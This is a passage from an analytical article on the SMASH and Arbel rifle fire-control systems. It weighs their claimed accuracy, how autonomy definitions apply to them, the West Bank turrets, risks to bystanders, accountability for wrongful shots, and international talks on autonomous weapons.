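Mor said in the Dutch announcement that SMASH needs "very minimal training", but Bliefernich said that learning to shoot down drones "takes a lot of time and practice". His students may need more practice than the Dutch soldiers did because they mostly fire at balloons attached to drones, which the course supervisor considers harder to hit than the drones. Lange does not report how often the students hit their targets.

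### Project Flytrap

The US Army and its allies have also used SMASH in Project Flytrap, a series of counter-drone exercises in Europe. In June 2025, American soldiers carried the SMASH 2000L at Hohenfels, Germany, and British troops brought the X4 on their own rifles, according to Army Recognition's *British Army Demonstrates SMASH X4 Sight Mounted on SA80A3 Rifle* (2025). The sight was one of several ways to destroy drones that got past detection and jamming. Task & Purpose's *Project Flytrap and the Army's answer to drone warfare* also describes shotgun shells that release a net.

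Colonel Donald Neal, whose regiment took part, told reporters that summer that "there's no one system or one solution" for drones, according to Army Times' *Project Flytrap shows there’s no ‘silver bullet’ for countering drones* (2025). He was speaking about counter-drone equipment in general.

After another round of the exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, reporters asked how many drones the troops had shot down with all the equipment there, and which systems had worked best. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Kruck replied that analysts were still examining the data and that the anecdotal results were unverified, according to Wright (2026), in *FlyTrap 5.0*. Kruck also said the Army wanted long exercises against a live opponent because equipment that works for an hour on an airfield may not work after 36 hours with tired soldiers in bad weather. The same caution applies to a two-day trial like the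 Dutch one.

The British announcements mention a "high probability" of hitting small drones but give no figure. None of these official accounts from Britain, Fort Sill or Flytrap includes a hit rate for SMASH. The armed forces that tested it before buying probably have such figures, for which a maker's total from a short trial is a weak substitute.

### Can Arbel triple the chance of a hit?

IWI does not specify whether "two to three times" refers to each round or to a whole burst, and the difference is large. If a soldier fires three rounds at a drone and each has a 10% chance of hitting, the chance that all three miss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 27%.

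Arbel does not control the first round, so that round's chance of hitting stays at 10%. If the device triples the chance for each of the other two, to 30%, the chance of missing with all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%. That leaves a 56% chance of at least one hit, about double the 27% without Arbel, even though the device tripled the accuracy of the two rounds it controlled. If it only doubled the accuracy of those rounds, the chance of at least one hit would be 42%.

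The 10% starting point is an assumption, but a lower one would not change the conclusion. For a three-round burst in which only the last two rounds become three times as accurate, the overall improvement is always below 2.34 times.

The result also depends on what the soldier would have done without Arbel. Arbel delays each shot until the rifle is steady, so a soldier firing without it can shoot faster. If he fired six rounds in the same time, each with a 10% chance of hitting, he would have a 47% chance of at least one hit, not far below Arbel's 56%. He would use twice as much ammunition, but that may matter little when a drone is about to explode beside him.

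All of these calculations treat the rounds as independent, but real shots often are not. If the soldier aims too far behind the drone, all three rounds may miss together, however steady the rifle. IWI's figure could therefore be right for a stationary target and much too high for a crossing drone.

The Jerusalem Post also gives Arbel a range of up to 450 metres with standard 5.56 mm ammunition, depending on the firing mode, but does not specify the size of the target. Ordinary rifles can already hit a person at that distance, so the figure shows little about what Arbel adds. A small drone would be much harder to hit at that range.

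## Do these systems automate the decision to fire?

Shooting at someone involves deciding whom to target, whether to use force, and when to fire. SMASH and Arbel automate only the timing, although the boxes SMASH draws around possible targets can also influence the shooter's choice. The dispute is mainly about how much human judgement is lost when a computer times the shot.

### What the definitions say

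The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive allows such a system to automate functions much like those of SMASH, including tracking potential targets, pointing them out to the operator and "timing of when to fire".

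SMASH on a rifle is therefore semi-autonomous, because the shooter chooses the target by locking on. Arbel is also semi-autonomous, since it has no picture of the target and so can't select one. The directive excludes "unguided munitions", and rifle bullets are unguided, but that exclusion seems to cover the ammunition rather than the equipment that controls the gun. Whether it covers both makes little practical difference, because semi-autonomous weapons don't need the approval from three senior officials that most autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding.

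The SMASH Hopper, a remote weapon station, is harder to classify because its "Automatic" mode is undefined. Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior approvals unless an exemption applies. The Hopper is therefore autonomous if its "Automatic" mode lets it pick its own targets, even if operators rarely use that mode. Otherwise, it is semi-autonomous.

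The directive does not require a "human in the loop", as the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* before the latest revision. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is more specific about controls, requiring that operators can see which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, and that they have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A shooter needs both when he is holding the trigger and waiting for the computer to fire.

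These definitions may change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

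The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly regards a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation, as the lawyer Aurel Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. A soldier using SMASH can make that judgement about a particular person before locking on. But the ICRC also wants attackers to keep gathering information until an attack starts and, where feasible, while it is under way, so a soldier who has pulled the trigger and is waiting for the shot would have to keep checking the scene.

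In its review of the directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) described remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous. Its *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons* calls Smart Shooter's West Bank weapons "remote-controlled gun turrets", but includes them in a warning about how weapons are developing. Min's Euronews report, *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*, uses the terms less carefully and calls the same turrets "autonomous guns", although a resident quoted in it describes a soldier pressing a button.

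### The turrets in the West Bank

By late September 2022 the Israeli army had placed a remote-controlled Smart Shooter weapon at a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022), which cited the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Two more stood on a guard tower above the crowded al-Aroub refugee camp, also in the southern West Bank. Soldiers inside the tower operated these two, which could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets.

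Residents of al-Aroub told the Associated Press, in the report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Hussein al Muzyeen, a shopkeeper, said people had learned to keep their doors and windows shut. Kamel abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described clashes almost every night and said the weapon was "even faster than the soldiers". He told Euronews that when the soldier spots a small boy, the soldier presses "a button or something" and the weapon then "fires by itself". Abu Hishesh was describing the weapon from outside the tower, but his account fits a turret that a computer controls after a soldier orders it to fire, and is not evidence that the turret chose the boy.

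The army said it was testing the system and that the turrets would not fire live rounds. It argued that soldiers could aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders, and that the technology made it easier to supervise them. Michal Mor of Smart Shooter said that a "man in the loop" always chose the target and that a person also selected the ammunition.

Issa Amro, a Hebron activist, said that hundreds of people walked past the checkpoint and that any failure could affect many of them. He said residents feared that someone might misuse or hack the weapon and that nobody would be held accountable. He also objected to Israeli companies using Palestinians for training and simulation. Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem said Israel was using technology to control civilians, and warned that sponge bullets can kill. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch said such technology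 removes some of the human judgement that policing requires, and spoke of a "slide toward the digital dehumanization of weapons systems".

Mor answers only the concern that a machine might choose whom to shoot. Amro's complaint about testing and Sadot's about control would apply equally to a turret that soldiers aimed entirely by hand.

In 2023 Human Rights Watch still described the turrets as recently installed in Hebron and Bethlehem. It is unclear whether the army has since ended the test, extended it or changed the ammunition.

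### Can the shooter still change his mind?

The best argument that a human makes the decision is that SMASH can delay or prevent an assisted shot, but the rifle does not fire unless someone pulls the trigger. However, the scene may change after the shooter pulls the trigger and before the rifle fires.

Suppose a soldier locks on to an armed man 100 metres away and pulls the trigger. One second later, a woman walks across the line of fire, just in front of the man, at 1.4 metres per second. If she is half a metre wide, she takes about 0.36 seconds to cross. The soldier might need 0.7 seconds to notice her and release the trigger, by which time she will have crossed. If the rifle fires as she crosses, the bullet hits her. If the shot is equally likely to come at any time in the three seconds after he pulls the trigger, the chance that it hits her is about 12% (0.36 ÷ 3).

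If she stops in the line of fire, the soldier can protect her by releasing the trigger, but only after those 0.7 seconds. To protect her from the moment she reaches the line, he has to notice her about 0.8 seconds earlier, allowing another 0.12 seconds for the bullet's flight. She is then still more than a metre from the line, where she is difficult to notice for someone concentrating on an aiming mark, especially through a magnified sight with a narrow view.

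A soldier with an ordinary rifle reacts no faster, but his rifle fires almost as soon as he pulls the trigger, so there is much less time for somebody to step into the line of fire. With SMASH, the risk lasts until the rifle lines up with the target, which may take a fraction of a second or as long as the two minutes that the instructor at Fort Sill mentioned.

The computer could also protect the woman. If she blocked the camera's view of the man, the software might lose track of him and not fire. Smart Shooter's patent also describes a firing zone that shrinks when other people move nearby. It is unclear whether the sight the company sells does either of these things.

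Arbel would not react to her. With rounds half a second to one second apart, up to two more could leave the rifle in the time the soldier needs to let go of the trigger, whereas an ordinary semi-automatic rifle stops firing if he hesitates.

### Does better aim protect bystanders?

Mor overstated the weapon's precision in telling Euronews that once a soldier has locked on and pressed the trigger, the round will go only to the legitimate target and "none of the bystanders can be hit by the weapon". Even at the 95% hit rate attributed to Smart Shooter, one round in twenty misses, and a rifle bullet can pass through one person and hit another. Tear gas, which the turrets at al-Aroub fired, spreads to everybody nearby however accurately the canister lands. The sight also cannot determine whether the person a soldier has locked on to is a legitimate target.

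Whether SMASH reduces the number of bystanders shot depends on the situation. Suppose 100 soldiers each fire one round at somebody they believe to be an enemy, and five of them are wrong. The advertised figures imply that soldiers without SMASH hit 24% of the time, so they would hit about one of the five innocent people, and 76 rounds would miss their targets. With SMASH, at 95%, they would hit nearly all five, but only five rounds would miss.

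SMASH therefore prevents 71 stray rounds but adds between three and four mistaken hits. This reduces the number of innocent people shot only if more than 5% of those stray rounds would have hit a bystander. That threshold equals the share of soldiers who chose the wrong person, whatever the two hit rates are, because each additional hit means one fewer stray round. Stray rounds may well be the greater danger in a packed street, but when a soldier fires at a lone figure at night, there is almost nobody for a stray round to hit, and the main risk is choosing the wrong person.

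The calculation assumes that soldiers fire the same number of rounds with either sight. If those with ordinary sights kept shooting until they hit, they would still hit the people they had wrongly chosen and would miss with many more rounds, so the comparison would favor SMASH considerably more.

Mor's stronger point in the same interview was that the soldier can look through the system to check that the target is legitimate. A good camera and a protected position could give an operator more time to notice that a supposed gunman is holding a phone. But a turret with an ordinary trigger would offer the same advantage.

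### Does it make shooting too easy?

Mor also argues that the turrets reduce casualties by keeping soldiers away from violence. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told the Associated Press that automated systems could reduce violence because they have no emotions and aim better. Only better aim clearly applies to a turret with a human operator, though an operator out of reach of thrown stones has less reason to shoot out of fear.

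The soldier operating a turret also risks less by shooting. Abu Hishesh's account of gas almost every night fits the worry that soldiers will fire more readily when doing so carries no risk for them, but it does not show that the turrets caused the firing. The Associated Press did not report how much gas soldiers used before the turrets arrived, and 2022 was already the deadliest year in the West Bank since 2006. A better test would compare the number of rounds fired per confrontation before and after installation, and at similar places without turrets. The army may be able to make this comparison from its ammunition records.

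Comparisons with drone pilots are of limited use here because the operators at al-Aroub were close to the crowd, though protected from it, in a tower overlooking the camp.

Another worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion without checking it. A soldier might think SMASH's box means the software has recognised an enemy, when it only marks a possible target. He might also feel reassured about his choice of target when the rifle fires, although this means only that the aim was good. The Dutch trials cannot show how common such mistakes are, because the soldiers were shooting at drones supplied as targets and could not have mistaken anyone for an enemy.

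### Does it matter less when the target is a drone?

The Pentagon and the ICRC both distinguish between targeting people and targeting machines. The ICRC recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable, and restricting the rest. The Pentagon's directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a staffed base or vehicle against equipment, such as incoming drones.

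The argument is sound for a weapon that can fire only at drones, but SMASH and Arbel also work against people. If a Hopper shot down drones over a base on its own while a soldier supervised, the US military could field it without senior review, but would need that review before letting it choose human targets. The gun and mount could be identical in both cases, so the safeguard would depend on the software and on who was allowed to change it.

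Shooting at drones also endangers people. A round that misses can hit someone when it falls, and a soldier may shoot down one of his own side's drones.

### Who is responsible for a wrongful shot?

If a soldier locks on to the wrong person, SMASH makes little difference to his responsibility, since he chose the target and ordered the attack. The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

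Responsibility is harder to assign if two people cross paths and the software transfers the lock from one to the other. The soldier has chosen one person and the gun shoots another, which the directive calls an "unintended engagement". He could blame the software, and the company could reply that he was watching the screen and had ordered the shot. With a rifle, he would also have steered the barrel towards the second person, whereas the mount of a remote weapon station might have followed that person by itself.

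Recorded footage could settle the dispute if it showed the lock-on, the trigger pull and the shot, with the time of each. Video of the victim alone would not show whether the soldier or the software had made the mistake. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but this does not give an injured civilian access to them. Footage would address Amro's concern about accountability only if the army kept it and independent investigators could see it. Mor has cited combat video as evidence for the sight, but a company has little reason to publicise the failures.

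### How close are they to choosing their own targets?

Scharre also warned that without international norms for "killer robots", it was only a matter of time before such systems used deadly force. His warning concerns lethality, which is separate from autonomy. Rifles fitted with SMASH already fire live rounds. A turret that chose its own targets would be autonomous under the directive even if it fired only sponge bullets, because the policy also covers non-lethal force.

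To make the Hopper autonomous, an engineer would have to remove the operator's choice of target and his order to fire. The station can already scan for targets and detect them, so much of the change could be in software. The patent's automatic lock-on after each shot would remove some of the operator's decisions if he could keep the trigger pressed throughout. On a handheld rifle, the shooter would still have to point the barrel at each new target and could refuse. Arbel is much further from autonomy, since it would need a camera, software to recognise targets and a powered mount.

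A system separate from the gun can also choose the target. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the US definition should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. If outside sensors sent the Hopper a stream of targets and the operator had a second or two to approve each one, a person would still be in the loop but would decide very little.

In November 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most of the states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant.

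SMASH on a rifle and Arbel would probably not be covered. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft by the convention's expert group, describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A Hopper that found and attacked its own targets with lethal force would fit that description, even if a soldier had specified the type of target beforehand.
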